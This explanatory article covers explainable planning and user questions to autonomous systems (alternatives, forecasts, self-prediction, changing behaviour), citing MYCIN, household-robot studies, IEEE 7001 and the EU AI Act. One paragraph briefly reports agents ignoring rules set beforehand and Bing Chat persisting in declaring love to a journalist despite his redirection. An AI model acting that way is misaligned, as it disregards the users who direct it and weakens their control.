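# Questions a User Should Be Able to Ask an Autonomous System: Alternatives, Consequences and Changes of Behaviour

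## The four questions and what each asks for

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Examples include a delivery robot that finds its own route and a language-model agent, a program that uses the kind of model behind chatbots to decide which searches, messages or purchases to make next. This independence makes the systems useful but also hard to supervise. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of how people's dealings with such agents go wrong, notes that users have fewer chances to intervene before an action takes effect once the agent stops waiting for input at every intermediate step.

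One way to regain some of that control is to ask the system questions. Researchers have mostly studied "Why did you do that?", a question about the reasons for a past action. But a person who still has to decide whether to let the system go ahead often needs to know what else it could do, what would follow from the action, what it would do in another situation, or how to make it behave differently.

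The terms "plan" and "policy" help distinguish these questions. A plan is a sequence of actions chosen in advance to reach a goal. A policy is whatever determines which action the system takes in each situation, whether written rules or a trained model. A person can usually read a plan, which covers the course of events the system expects, but it is much harder to read a policy, which covers every situation the system might meet, including those nobody has thought of.

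*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, concluded that people's why-questions are contrastive, meaning that they have the form "Why A rather than B?" B, the stated or implied alternative, is called the foil. When the foil is unstated, the listener has to guess it. Willie Sutton, asked why he robbed banks, famously replied that the money was there. His reply fits the question "Why rob banks rather than other places?", but the questioner presumably meant "Why rob banks rather than not rob at all?"

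Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, tested how people make this guess. They gave four groups, 200 participants in all, the same fifteen short scenes. One group picked the foil that a questioner had in mind. Its choices tracked what another group thought could have happened instead (a correlation of 0.82) more closely than what a third group had expected to happen next (0.58). Language models were less reliable. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice matched the human group's in 12 of the 15 scenes, GPT-5.2's in 10 and a small Qwen model's in 5. Newer models may do better, but if an agent states which foil it has assumed, the user can correct it.

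### A trip to a 14:00 meeting

Suppose a travel agent program must get its user to a meeting at 14:00 and has found two tickets. The figures are invented.

| | Train | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €90 | €140 |
| Arrival | 13:10 | 12:20 |
| Refundable | No | Yes |
| Chance of missing the meeting | 8% | 3% |

The program picks the train. Before it pays, the user can put four questions to it, and a different kind of fact settles each.

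### What would make an answer true

"What else could you do to get me there by 14:00?" asks for options. Let *s* be the present situation and *A(s)* the set of actions the system can take in it. A true answer names only members of *A(s)*, so an answer that offers the flight is false if the flight has sold out. "Nothing else" is a stronger claim because a single overlooked option makes it false. The word "could" is also ambiguous. The program could book a bus that arrives at 16:00, since nothing prevents the purchase, but the user would miss the meeting. A builder has to decide whether the answer covers every action open to the system or only those from which it can still reach the goal.

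To answer at all, the system needs a description of its options and the conditions under which each is available. Planners, which are programs that search for a plan, have this description by design. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) points out that planning models by convention describe what can be done and leave out advice on how to choose. A trained policy that maps a situation directly to an action might not have any such description.

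"What will happen if you book the train?" asks for a consequence forecast, a statement of what is likely to happen if the system takes a given action. Its accuracy depends on what actually happens. If the system forecasts an 8% chance of missing the meeting, one missed meeting doesn't show that the figure was wrong. The figure is right if about 8 in 100 trips of this kind end in a missed meeting. A forecast can also leave out what the user most needed to know, such as that the ticket is not refundable, even if every statement in it is true.

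A forecast requires a world model, which is a component of the system or a separate program that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. Statistics about past travellers are a poor substitute. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review of explanation in robotics, sorts questions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", whose rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns *P(y | x)*, the probability of *y* among cases where *x* holds. Doing concerns *P(y | do(x), z)*, the probability of *y* when someone brings *x* about and then observes *z*. If anxious travellers tend to fly and also leave home early, people who fly will miss few meetings partly because they leave early, so booking a flight for a traveller who leaves late would not reproduce their record.

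"What would you do if the flight cost €80?" is about the system rather than the world. The answer is a self-prediction, a system's statement of what it would do in a situation it is not in. For a policy *π* and an imagined situation *s′*, the answer is true if it names *π(s′)*, the action the policy would select in that situation. The action need not be sensible, so a program that would foolishly stay with the train answers correctly if it says so. Many language-model agents choose partly at random, and for them a true answer states how often each action would occur. The question also leaves some details open, such as whether the flight still arrives at 12:20, and the answer holds only for the details the system assumes.

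To say what it would do in an imagined situation, the system needs access to its own policy, either by reading the rules or by running them on that situation. A world model alone is not enough, because it predicts what follows an action but not which action the system would choose. However, a forecast that reaches beyond the next step must include some prediction of the system's own actions. If the train is cancelled, for example, what happens next depends partly on whether the program rebooks.

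The last question is "How do I get you to choose refundable tickets?" An answer names a change *c*, which may be a setting, an instruction, a different goal or new training. The answer is true if the policy after the change, *π_c*, selects the behaviour the user asked for in the situations the user meant. To be useful, the answer must also name a change the user can make. The system therefore needs a way to be changed that actually affects its policy, and a way to predict what it will do afterwards.

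Deployed agents do not always have an answer to the fourth question that the user can act on. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes agents that did not follow rules set before they ran, and products in which users could stop an unwanted behaviour only by switching off the whole capability. The paper also describes how a journalist repeatedly tried to steer Microsoft's Bing Chat back to ordinary search tasks while it kept declaring its love for him. The eventual remedy was a limit on session length, which is a change to the product. During the conversation, the fourth question apparently had no true answer that he could have acted on.

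### What a record of past actions leaves out

Most systems can keep a log of the situations they were in, the actions they took and perhaps what followed. The log is the natural source for answers about the past, but none of the four questions is about that. The travel program's log will show that it booked the train. It may not show the flight, and it will not show a coach that the program never looked up. The log's only evidence about how this trip will turn out is how earlier trips did.

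Self-prediction has a deeper problem than missing entries, because different policies can produce the same log. One program could always book the cheapest ticket that arrives in time, and another could always book a train if one arrives in time. Both would book the €90 train and leave the same entry in the log. If the flight cost €80, the first would book the flight and the second would still book the train. Any finite log fits many policies that would act differently in situations outside it, and a longer log rules out only some of them. For the fourth question, the log has no entry for a change that nobody has made. Logs are still useful, because past trips can inform a world model and an engineer can alter a logged situation and run the system on it again.

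The expert systems of the 1970s, which applied rules collected from human experts, show how much a record can explain. One of them, MYCIN, advised physicians on infections. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by MYCIN's developers, traces the program's explanations to a debugging aid. By 1973, a user could type RULE when the program asked for a fact and see the rule behind the request. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added HOW. Scott, Clancey and colleagues described the result in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (1977), and their revised version, *Methods for Generating Explanations*, includes sample sessions.

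In one example, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. The program first restates the user's question as it has interpreted it. It then displays the rule it is trying, showing which conditions are already established and which one is still open. A second WHY moves up to the goal that the rule serves. HOW moves down to the rules or user replies that established a condition. Both commands use a "history tree", which records each goal, the rules that MYCIN tried for it, and whether each rule succeeded or why it failed.

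A user could also ask HOW about a goal that MYCIN had yet to reach, but the tree was not enough to answer this. Scott and colleagues explain that a record shows how the program got to the current step, but showing where the step will lead takes knowledge of how the program applies its rules. An early hint of the fourth question came in 1973, when Gorry, reviewing work at M.I.T. on a program for kidney disease, wanted explanations that would let an expert find and correct a faulty step. The developers of MYCIN admit that their RULE command fell short of this.

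### Where "Why not B?" belongs

MYCIN users could ask why the program had ruled out streptococcus. To answer, MYCIN searched for rules that could have led to that conclusion and found one. It then checked why that rule had not applied in this case. The rule required a round organism, and this one was rod-shaped.

"Why not B?" is therefore partly a question about the past and partly a question about what is possible, because it asks about a choice the system has already made and an option it did not take. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, notes that a trace containing only the rules that fired cannot answer such questions. This objection does not apply to MYCIN, whose history tree also recorded failures. His second objection, which is harder to overcome, is that there are indefinitely many reasons why something did not happen, nearly all of them irrelevant to the person asking,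 so the program needs some criterion for picking the few that matter.

Later writers disagree about how to classify contrastive questions. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, which concerns agents programmed in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, treats them as "Why?" questions about something the agent did, whereas a counterfactual question is a hypothetical about something it did not do. Marfil and colleagues place "Why did I do this instead of that?" on the rung of imagining, next to "What if I had acted differently?", and keep "What if I do X?" on the rung of doing. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of why-question: "Why P rather than Q?", where the foil Q is hypothetical, and "Why P but Q?", where both events took place. A log can at least supply both events in the second kind, such as a train today and a flight last month.

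Asking whether the system considered B at the time resolves much of this disagreement. If the travel program compared the flight with the train and stored the comparison, it can answer "Why not the flight?" by looking up the result. If it never considered the flight, someone now has to work out what the flight would have offered, which requires a set of options and a world model. Winikoff also requires that a valid foil be something the agent did not do but could have done instead. Any good answer to "Why not B?" therefore either depends on an answer to "What else could you do?" or shows that B was never an option.

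### The six questions of explainable planning

By 2017 the range of questions had widened. Fox and colleagues listed six that a planner should be able to answer and discussed what counts as a response to each.

1. *Why did you do that?* In a long plan the answer may be that this action makes a later one possible. In a short plan the user can see as much, and the question more likely carries an unspoken "I would have done B".
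2. *Why didn't you do something else?* The answer shows that a plan with the user's alternative has a flaw, or at least is no better. To show this, the planner must infer whether the user is comparing time, money or something else.
3. *Why is your proposal more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine?* Here the user names the measure. If the planner optimised a different one, saying so is a valid explanation, provided its plan wins on the original measure.
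4. *Why can't you do that?* The answer has to show that no plan exists. Even where a program can prove this by exhaustive search, turning the search into a short argument is very hard.
5. *Why do I need to replan now?* The answer identifies what the plan depended on that has turned out not to hold.
6. *Why do I not need to replan now?* The answer shows why a surprising event does no harm to the plan, or why it was to be expected.

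Fox and colleagues' example for the second question involves two planetary rovers. The planner had sent Rover0 to sample a rock, and the user wanted to know why Rover1 did not do it. They barred Rover0 from that action and ran the planner again. The new plan took about 63 time units, compared with 53 for the original. A log of the first plan would not contain the new plan's duration, because the planner produced the new plan only after the user asked.

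All six questions begin with "why" and concern a plan that the system has made, has failed to make or is carrying out. The second and third overlap with "What else could you do?", and answering them involves some forecasting. None covers what the planner would do in a different situation or how to change the way it chooses. Fox and colleagues briefly come close to both. They mention a user who wonders whether ten more minutes of computing would produce a significantly better plan, and they propose describing the exchange between user and planner in terms of new constraints to add and alternatives to explore.

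Researchers on human-computer interaction had already raised versions of the missing questions. In *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021) collected the user questions stated or implied in 222 papers. They list "What would the system do if I did Y?" and "How can I tell the system what I (don't) want?" under scrutability, and "How do changes affect the rest of the system?" under debugging by end users. They add that such questions do not always come from actual users, so finding them in the literature is weak evidence that anyone outside research wants to ask them.

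## Deciding which questions a system must answer

The research literature suggests questions that users might ask, but the people who will use a system are a better source. A builder should consult them early, because each kind of question needs its own data, and the system can answer only if it has been set up to keep that data. The procedure has five steps.

1. *Show people the system at work.* They should resemble the intended users and see it at the moment when they would have questions, such as just before it spends their money.
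2. *Collect their questions.* People write down what they want to know before they see any examples. The builder keeps everything, including complaints and commands.
3. *Sort the questions* by what would make an answer true. The first word is a poor guide. A second person sorts a sample to check that the categories are clear.
4. *Have people rate the importance of each type.* Everyone rates the same list, including questions they did not think of themselves.
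5. *List the data that each type needs*, and check whether the system has it.

### What people ask a household robot

The fullest example of this procedure concerns household robots. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 people online and drew on a pool of 15 videos and 7 written reports. The videos averaged about 35 seconds and came from public demonstrations of robots folding laundry, putting away groceries or cooking. Each report listed what a robot had done while its owner was out, and a few included a failure such as a broken plate.

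Each participant watched four or five videos and read two reports. After each one they wrote two questions about the behaviour they had seen and two more that such a robot should be able to answer. They rated each of their questions from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important).

Participants wrote 2,037 questions, and the researchers kept 1,893. One researcher sorted these into 12 categories and 70 subcategories, which he derived from the questions. A second person re-sorted 96 of the questions and chose the same category for 79% of them.

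| Category | Example from a participant | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Execution details | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" | 21.4% |
| Abilities | "Can you wash the dishes for me too?" | 12.6% |
| Assessment of the task | "How easy did you find closing the cupboard?" | 10.7% |
| Why | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" | 9.8% |
| State of the environment | "What items do we have to make a meal?" | 8.1% |
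| Time | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" | 6.5% |
| How did you know | "How does the robot know when the food is ready to be served?" | 6.4% |
| Mental state | "Did you enjoy the task?" | 6.2% |
| Potential issues | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" | 6.1% |
| How did you decide | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" | 5.4% |
| Future actions | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" | 4.3% |
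| Technical details | "How do you see the objects around you?" | 2.7% |

The counts behind these shares add up to 1,948 rather than 1,893, perhaps because some questions went into two categories.

Questions about potential issues were uncommon, but the people who asked them rated them highest, at 4.01 on average. Why-questions averaged 3.58, and only questions about the robot's mental state scored lower, at 3.53. These averages come from a statistical model that adjusts for some people giving higher ratings to everything. Of the 118 questions about potential issues, 77 were "what if" questions and most of the others asked how the robot makes sure it does a task correctly, so the 4.01 is not a rating of "what if" questions alone.

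The gap of 0.43 between potential issues and "why" is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0007), but it is modest. Participants differed more than that in how high they tended to rate questions overall (standard deviation 0.58), and no category averaged below 3.5. Participants rated only questions they had written themselves. Someone who thinks to ask what a robot would do in a kitchen fire probably cares about the answer, so the ranking shows how much each type of question mattered to the people who asked it. The ranking might be different if everyone had rated the same list, which is why everyone does so in step 4.

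Questions also varied with experience. The 24 participants who reported more experience with robots devoted 15.7% of their questions to execution details, compared with 23.3% for the other 76. The more experienced group's share of questions about potential issues was 4.6 percentage points higher. Perhaps people ask more "what if" questions once they know the basics, but the study compared different people and did not follow anyone over time.

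### Where the four questions appear

None of the 12 categories exactly matches any of the four questions. "What else could you do?" is closest to the questions about abilities, but a question about whether the robot can wash the dishes too is about an additional task, not another way to do the current one. "Can you do that faster?" is a closer match, and 63 questions were of that type. Another 33 why-questions named an alternative that the robot had not chosen.

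Requests for forecasts of consequences have no category of their own. One participant's question, "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?", was about a consequence but was classified under assessment of the task. Such requests may have been scarce because the robot had already finished in the reports and most of the videos participants saw, so no action was pending. A user who has to approve an action would presumably ask for forecasts more often.

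Requests for self-prediction are easier to find, since the 77 "what if" questions include many of them, but some questions are ambiguous. "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" could be a request for a forecast (whether the clothing would get dirty) or a self-prediction (whether the robot would pick it up). Wachowiak and colleagues suggest resolving such ambiguity by having participants also write an answer that would satisfy them.

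The dataset is least reliable on the fourth question, how to make the system behave differently. The researchers removed 144 entries, most of which were commands phrased as questions, such as "Could you clean the fridge?" The rest were unclear, apart from a few jokes. Removing commands makes sense in a dataset of questions that call for an answer, but it also removes some of the evidence a builder could use to judge whether users need a way to change the system. Since commands were most of the 144, there were at least 73 of them, or 3.6% of everything participants wrote, and the share could be close to 7%. Commands may have been about as common as questions about potential issues.

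Not all of them were requests to behave differently, since cleaning the fridge is just another job. But the instructions had discouraged such requests by asking for questions that would make the robot explain itself. Other requests probably remain in the data under different labels. "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?" counts as a why-question, yet the person who wrote it seems to want the robot to ask next time. Similarly, Wachowiak and colleagues acknowledge that a participant who asked whether the robot was afraid that a plate would fall off the counter may have wanted the robot to move it. The dataset therefore undercounts requests to change behaviour by an unknown amount, and their absence from the table doesn't mean that nobody wants to make them.

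### Why other studies found a different mix

In an earlier study of planning programs, almost all the questions people asked were "why" questions. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people animations of three plans. In one a family crossed a river by boat, in another trucks and aeroplanes delivered six packages, and in the third a robot arranged objects on a grid. Participants watched each animation until they ran out of new questions. Of the 168 questions they wrote, 157 (93%) were "why" questions, compared with 9.8% for the household robots. Another 6 were "what" questions and 5 were "how" questions.

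Part of the gap comes from how the two studies sorted questions. Krarup and colleagues sorted them by question word, while Wachowiak and colleagues put "How did you decide?" in a separate category from "why". Combining those two categories in the household study still gives only about 15%.

The instructions also differed. For the second and third animations, Krarup and colleagues told participants to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan, which favours why-questions. For the first animation they accepted any question, but 65 of 67 were still why-questions. In the household study, half of the questions answered a prompt to go beyond the task on screen, which invites questions about abilities and hypothetical situations.

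What people saw and already knew probably mattered more. Krarup and colleagues described each scenario in detail and the animation then showed the plan being carried out, so participants had little reason to ask what the program had done or could do, but they still didn't know why it had chosen that plan. The household participants knew almost nothing about the robot's abilities or limits. The stimulus also had an effect within the household study, where 36% of the questions about written reports concerned execution details, compared with 16% of those about videos, in which people could see the details for themselves.

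Counting why-questions can also obscure what people want. One of Krarup and colleagues' participants asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman and added that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. This person had an alternative plan in mind and might have preferred to see it worked out than to hear a reason. Of the 168 questions, 35 compared the planner's action with a specific alternative. Krarup and colleagues answer such questions by having the planner produce a plan that includes the user's alternative, which also answers "What else could you do?"

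The 93% is a rough figure for one kind of setting, since it comes from 15 participants who each wrote roughly 11 questions. It could also change over time. Krarup and colleagues describe a planner for automated drilling whose users at first asked mostly about its model as a whole. Once they understood and trusted the model, they were more likely to ask about particular actions and their alternatives. A builder should therefore repeat the exercise after people have used the system for a while.

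### Demand for answers that people have never had

Lim and Dey (2009) studied demand for explanations of context-aware applications, which adapt to circumstances such as the user's location. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) reports that Lim and Dey gathered questions online from people who were given scenarios involving such applications. The resulting types included "why", "why not", "what else", "what if", certainty and control. Judging by their names, "what else", "what if" and control come close to questions about options, hypothetical situations and ways of changing the system. Liao and colleagues also draw on the study to warn that people may want a type of explanation more once they know it exists.

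Liao and colleagues built their own question bank by listing existing methods for explaining machine-learning models and working out which user questions each method could answer. The bank had nine types of question. Three covered the model's training data, its output and its performance, and the others were "how", "why", "why not", "what if", "how to be that" and "how to still be this". "How to be that" asks what would have to be different about a case for the model to give another result. A loan applicant might ask it to find out how much more income would have led to approval. It differs from the fourth question, which concerns changing the system, because only the applicant's case changes and the model stays the same.

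They then interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners who worked on IBM products. The practitioners listed questions that their users ask before seeing cards with questions from the bank. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, and the bank's types covered 124 of them. Of the other 46, Liao and colleagues set aside 22 that applied only to a particular product and used the remaining 24 to extend the bank. The additions included the fourth question, how users can change the system, which had been missing from a bank based on the methods available at the time.

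The practitioners gave "what if" and the two "how to" types low priority and recalled only three such questions from users. Users may not have thought to ask them because few commercial products offered answers, which may explain the apparent conflict with the high ratings in the household study. Some practitioners saw a use for these types once the interview raised the idea. One suggested that supply-chain managers could adjust a recommendation and see the effect on cost.

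Many of the products also differed from household robots by giving analyses or recommendations to a person who then made the decision. That person has less reason to ask what the program would do when nobody is watching. Liao and colleagues caution that they heard about users through designers, so the low ranking is weak evidence of what users want, and even weaker evidence of what users of autonomous systems want.

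Taking a ranking from someone else's study is therefore risky. A builder can borrow the study's categories to check that no type of question is missing, but should collect the counts and ratings from people in the situation where the system will be used.

### What data each type needs

Many systems now use a language model to put answers into words, which makes missing data easy to overlook. Wachowiak and colleagues point out that a model without the relevant records may make up a plausible answer. They discuss data needs by starting with the question and then identifying what the robot must record or be able to work out.

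To answer questions about execution details, a robot needs a history of its actions, with times, places and the objects involved. Questions about the environment require observations made during the task, and the robot may have to take extra actions to get them, such as checking where things are. Answers about abilities can come from a fixed list or from a program that predicts which tasks the robot can complete. To say whether a task went well, the robot needs information about what the user expected and how it usually performs. To answer "How did you know?", it needs the source of the belief, such as a camera image or an instruction.

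A builder can't answer "What would you do if...?" from a log. If the system has no readable rules, the builder needs a means of replay, which is running the system on a recorded or constructed situation to see what it does. To answer questions about how to change the system, the builder needs a list of the settings and instructions that actually affect its choices, and test cases that show their effect. It's better to identify these needs during planning than after launch, because a means of replay is much harder to add than another field in a log.

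### What the IEEE standard asks for

Users, customers and lawmakers can all decide what a system must answer. Customers can require a standard in a contract, and lawmakers can impose legal duties. The most relevant standard is IEEE 7001, from a large professional body for engineers. It was published on 4 March 2022, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, and is free to read.

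Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups, namely users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, give the levels for users in short form, based on a draft that they found to match the published standard in the relevant respects:

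| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | Accessible information, including scenarios and general principles of operation |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's latest activity |
| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of its activity in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

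Level 3 covers "Why did you do that?" Level 4 concerns self-prediction. Its short form could also describe an explanation of a past action, but Winfield and colleagues' example of a higher level of explainability than "why" is a care robot that can answer "what would you do if I fell down?" In their short form, none of the levels requires a list of alternatives, a forecast of consequences or directions for changing the system, though a builder could include some of these in the scenarios of level 1 or the training material of level 2.

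Even level 4 requires less than a user might assume. Winfield and colleagues explain that the test for each level is whether the property is demonstrably present. The draft's definition of transparency does require honest information, but a robot could pass by having the function without anyone measuring how often its self-predictions match what it later does. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that the standard gives no advice on how to design transparency into a system. Many of the designers Schor and colleagues studied did not find its recommendations particularly appropriate. For a builder, the standard is mainly useful as a precedent for explicitly requiring self-prediction.

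### What the EU AI Act requires

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act bear on user questions, though neither explicitly requires an answer to any of the four. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, a legal class that includes certain uses in areas such as hiring, credit and education. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Good answers to "What else could you do?" and "What would you do if...?" would help an overseer understand a system's limitations, but the article does not specify how that understanding should be provided. Being able to stop or override a system also does not fully address the fourth question, because it does not show anyone how to get better behaviour next time.

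Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role in certain decisions based on its output, and the main elements of those decisions. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful. This is close to a why-question about the past, so an applicant could learn what counted against her without learning what would have led to a different decision.

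An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 is among those duties. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, so an organisation relying on the delay should check whether it covers that article. A program that books train tickets for its owner is unlikely to fall under either article, so its builder will have to set priorities on other grounds.

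### A priority table for the travel program

Setting priorities by multiplying how often people ask a question by how important they rate it would mostly reproduce the order of frequency in the household data. The shares range from 2.7% to 21.4%, while the average ratings all lie between about 3.5 and 4. "Why" (9.8 × 3.58, or about 35) would therefore rank ahead of potential issues (6.1 × 4.01, or about 24) despite its lower rating, and rare questions about serious failures would end up near the bottom.

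For an autonomous system, it seems better to start with questions where a missing or wrong answer could cause the user a permanent loss. Common questions that the system can answer from data it already holds come next, because they take little work to support. Ratings can then help order the rest.

Suppose the builder of the travel program shows it to 40 travellers and pauses it just before it pays for the €90 train. The travellers write down their questions and commands, then all rate the same list. The shares and ratings below are invented.

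| What travellers ask | Share | Rating | What the answer needs | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do I lose the money if the meeting moves?" | 14% | 4.4 | Ticket conditions, and the chance of a change of plan | 1: the €90 is gone once the program pays |
| "What would you do if my train didn't run?" | 6% | 4.5 | Replay with the train removed | 2: the program might buy another ticket without asking |
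| "When do I arrive?" | 31% | 3.7 | The timetable entry for the ticket | 3: very common, and the data is there |
| "What else gets me there by 14:00?" | 22% | 3.9 | All tickets found, with current availability, and a note of what the program did not search | 4: common, but the program must recheck availability |
| "Always get refundable tickets." | 9% | 4.1 | A setting that affects every booking, and test trips to check it | 5: until it works, the user can refuse each ticket |
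| "Why not the flight?" | 18% | 3.6 | The stored comparison of train and flight | 6: the list of alternatives already answers much of it |

The fifth entry is a command, so a builder who followed the household study would have removed it. It belongs in the table because the traveller is asking the system to change its behaviour. The command is a standing instruction, which the system is meant to follow in all later tasks until the user withdraws it.

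The question about the train that doesn't run would have ranked last if share had been multiplied by rating. It is also the hardest of the six to support, because it needs replay, which the builder may not have ready in time. If replay isn't ready, the program can ask the user before it buys any replacement ticket. The user would then make the decision when the situation arises and would have less need of a prediction beforehand.

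## Answering "What else could you do?"

A user who asks about alternatives may already have one in mind, as in "Why not the flight?", or may want the system to suggest some. A planner can handle a named alternative with the same search that produced its plan. If the user doesn't name one, the system must also choose which of many alternatives to show.

### Planning again with the user's alternative

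Cashmore, Collins and colleagues built a prototype that wraps around an existing planner and answers contrastive questions (*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, 2019). Krarup and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the prototype, later defined the method in full and tested it. For the travel program, the method would have six steps.

1. *Collect the inputs.* These are the user's question ("Why the train rather than the flight?"), the current plan and the planning problem, which lists the possible actions, the starting situation and the goal.
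2. *Turn the foil into a constraint*, a condition that the new plan must meet. Here the new plan must include the flight.
3. *Add the constraint to the planning problem.*
4. *Run the same planner on the new problem.* The user has named only part of a plan, so the planner fills in the rest, such as how to reach the airport.
5. *Check the new plan against the original problem.* Step 3 altered the problem, so this check confirms that the planner could have proposed the new plan in the first place.
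6. *Compare the two plans.* The flight costs €50 more, arrives 50 minutes earlier and gives the user a right to a refund.

The user can then ask about either plan, and each new question adds a constraint. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) calls the plan from step 4 a contrastive or hypothetical plan. It calls the account of how this plan differs from the original a contrastive explanation.

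Krarup and colleagues write *Π* for the original problem, *φ* for the constraint and *Π × φ* for the problem with the constraint added. Every plan for *Π × φ* is also a plan for *Π*, so if the original plan was the best possible by the planner's own measure, the new one can't be better. If the new plan is better, the original was not the best possible and the user was right to question it.

Because the constraint is added to the problem and not to the planner, a builder can keep a planner that users already trust. But users can only ask for things that the problem has terms for. In Krarup and colleagues' example, a user thinks a pallet took too long to get from one shelf to another, but the problem has no term for the time between two actions. The user would have to make the request indirectly, through a series of constraints that push the two actions closer together.

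### The main kinds of constraint

Krarup and colleagues took their constraints from the questions in their study of animated plans. Seven types of contrastive question covered 151 of the 168 questions. The table combines the three types that concern timing and uses examples from the travel program.

| Question | Constraint | Change to the planning problem | Questions of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
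| "Why book the train?" | Forbid the action | The goal requires a marker that the action would delete | 75 |
| "Why book the train at this point rather than the flight?" | Replace the action | Planning restarts from the situation just after the replacement | 35 |
| "Why not book the flight?" | Force the action | The action leaves a marker, and the goal requires that marker | 17 |
| "Why book the train before the hotel?" | Reverse the order | Booking the train requires a marker that booking the hotel leaves | 10 |
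| "Why book today?" | Change the time | The action requires a permission that holds only at certain times | 14 |

The choice of constraint affects what the comparison means. Replacing an action keeps everything that came before it, including steps that only made sense for the original choice. If the plan starts with a taxi to the railway station, replacing the train with a flight keeps that taxi ride, which makes flying look worse than it is. Forbidding the train and forcing the flight lets the planner rearrange the whole trip. This is fairer before the trip starts, but replacement suits a plan already under way, when the user is at the station.

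A planner can also satisfy a constraint in a way the user didn't expect. In Krarup and colleagues' main example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets between shelves in a warehouse. Jerry delivers both pallets in the original plan, and the user asks why he doesn't deliver them in the opposite order. The planner satisfies the resulting constraint by giving one of the pallets to Tom. The new plan takes 27.5 time units instead of 20.0, but it doesn't show Jerry making both deliveries in the new order. To see that, the user would also have to require that Jerry make both deliveries.

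### When the forced action achieves nothing

In Cashmore and colleagues' version of the warehouse, Tom drives away from a shelf that still has a pallet on it, and the user asks why he doesn't pick it up. The planner adds the pickup to the plan, and the total time rises from 20.0 to 23.5 units. But Tom immediately puts the pallet back on the same shelf, and Jerry delivers it as before. The extra 3.5 units come from a pointless action, so the user still doesn't know whether Tom could usefully have made the delivery.

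The travel program could make the same mistake. If it must book the flight and the flight is fully refundable, the cheapest plan is to book the flight, cancel it and take the train. This meets the constraint for a total of €90, so the user's alternative would appear to cost nothing extra.

The builder can detect this case by removing the forced action, along with any action that only undoes it, and checking whether the plan still reaches the goal. If it does, the forced action contributed nothing. The builder can then forbid the train as well, or state the constraint as an outcome ("the user travels by air") rather than as a booking.

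Krarup and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by requiring a chain of effects from the forced action to one of the goals. This worked only partly. When they forced Tom to set up a shelf that the deliveries didn't need, the planner satisfied this requirement by having him put a pallet down there and pick it up again on the way to its destination. The plan took 29.0 time units, and three of its actions could have been removed without affecting the result.

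### What solving again costs

An answer that needs a second search is useful in conversation only if it arrives quickly. Krarup and colleagues measured the delay on 12 standard planning problems involving stacking crates, running lifts and scheduling the crew of a space station. They generated ten random questions of each of the seven types for each problem, 840 in all, and gave the planner three minutes per question (six for one slow problem).

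For each of the 12 problems, the median extra time to a first plan was under 4 seconds, but one constraint added 117 seconds and another saved 245. A constraint can save time by ruling out dead ends that the planner would otherwise have explored.

These times cover only the questions for which the planner found a plan. It ran out of time on 86 of the 840, or about 10%. Questions about forbidding an action failed most often, 30 times out of 120, perhaps because some of the forbidden actions were essential to the goal. None of the failures proved that no plan existed, so a system should tell the user that it found no plan in three minutes, not that the alternative is impossible.

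Users often ask several questions in a row, so Krarup and colleagues also added up to 12 constraints, one after another, to 30 problems, giving the planner five minutes each time. The planner found a plan with all 12 constraints for 20 of the problems. Users of the full system asked about five questions on average, and three problems failed at or before the fifth constraint. When a problem became unsolvable in the time allowed, the cause was usually a single constraint rather than a steady increase in difficulty.

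The random questions also exposed weaknesses in the original plans. On the harder problems, many of the constrained plans were better than the originals, and one constraint shortened a plan of about 256 time units by 85. The questions were not aimed at any visible flaw, so a user who sees something odd in a plan has good reason to ask about it. The figures come from one planner on problems with a complete formal description, and they don't show how long a travel program would wait for a booking site to respond.

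### Choosing the measure

An alternative is better or worse only by some measure, which planning researchers call a metric. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that takes road A when another route would have taken longer. According to the paper, this comparison shows that the vehicle chose road A to save time, but that follows only if saving time was the vehicle's goal. If it was avoiding tolls and road A happened to be faster too, the explanation would be wrong even though the comparison of times was correct.

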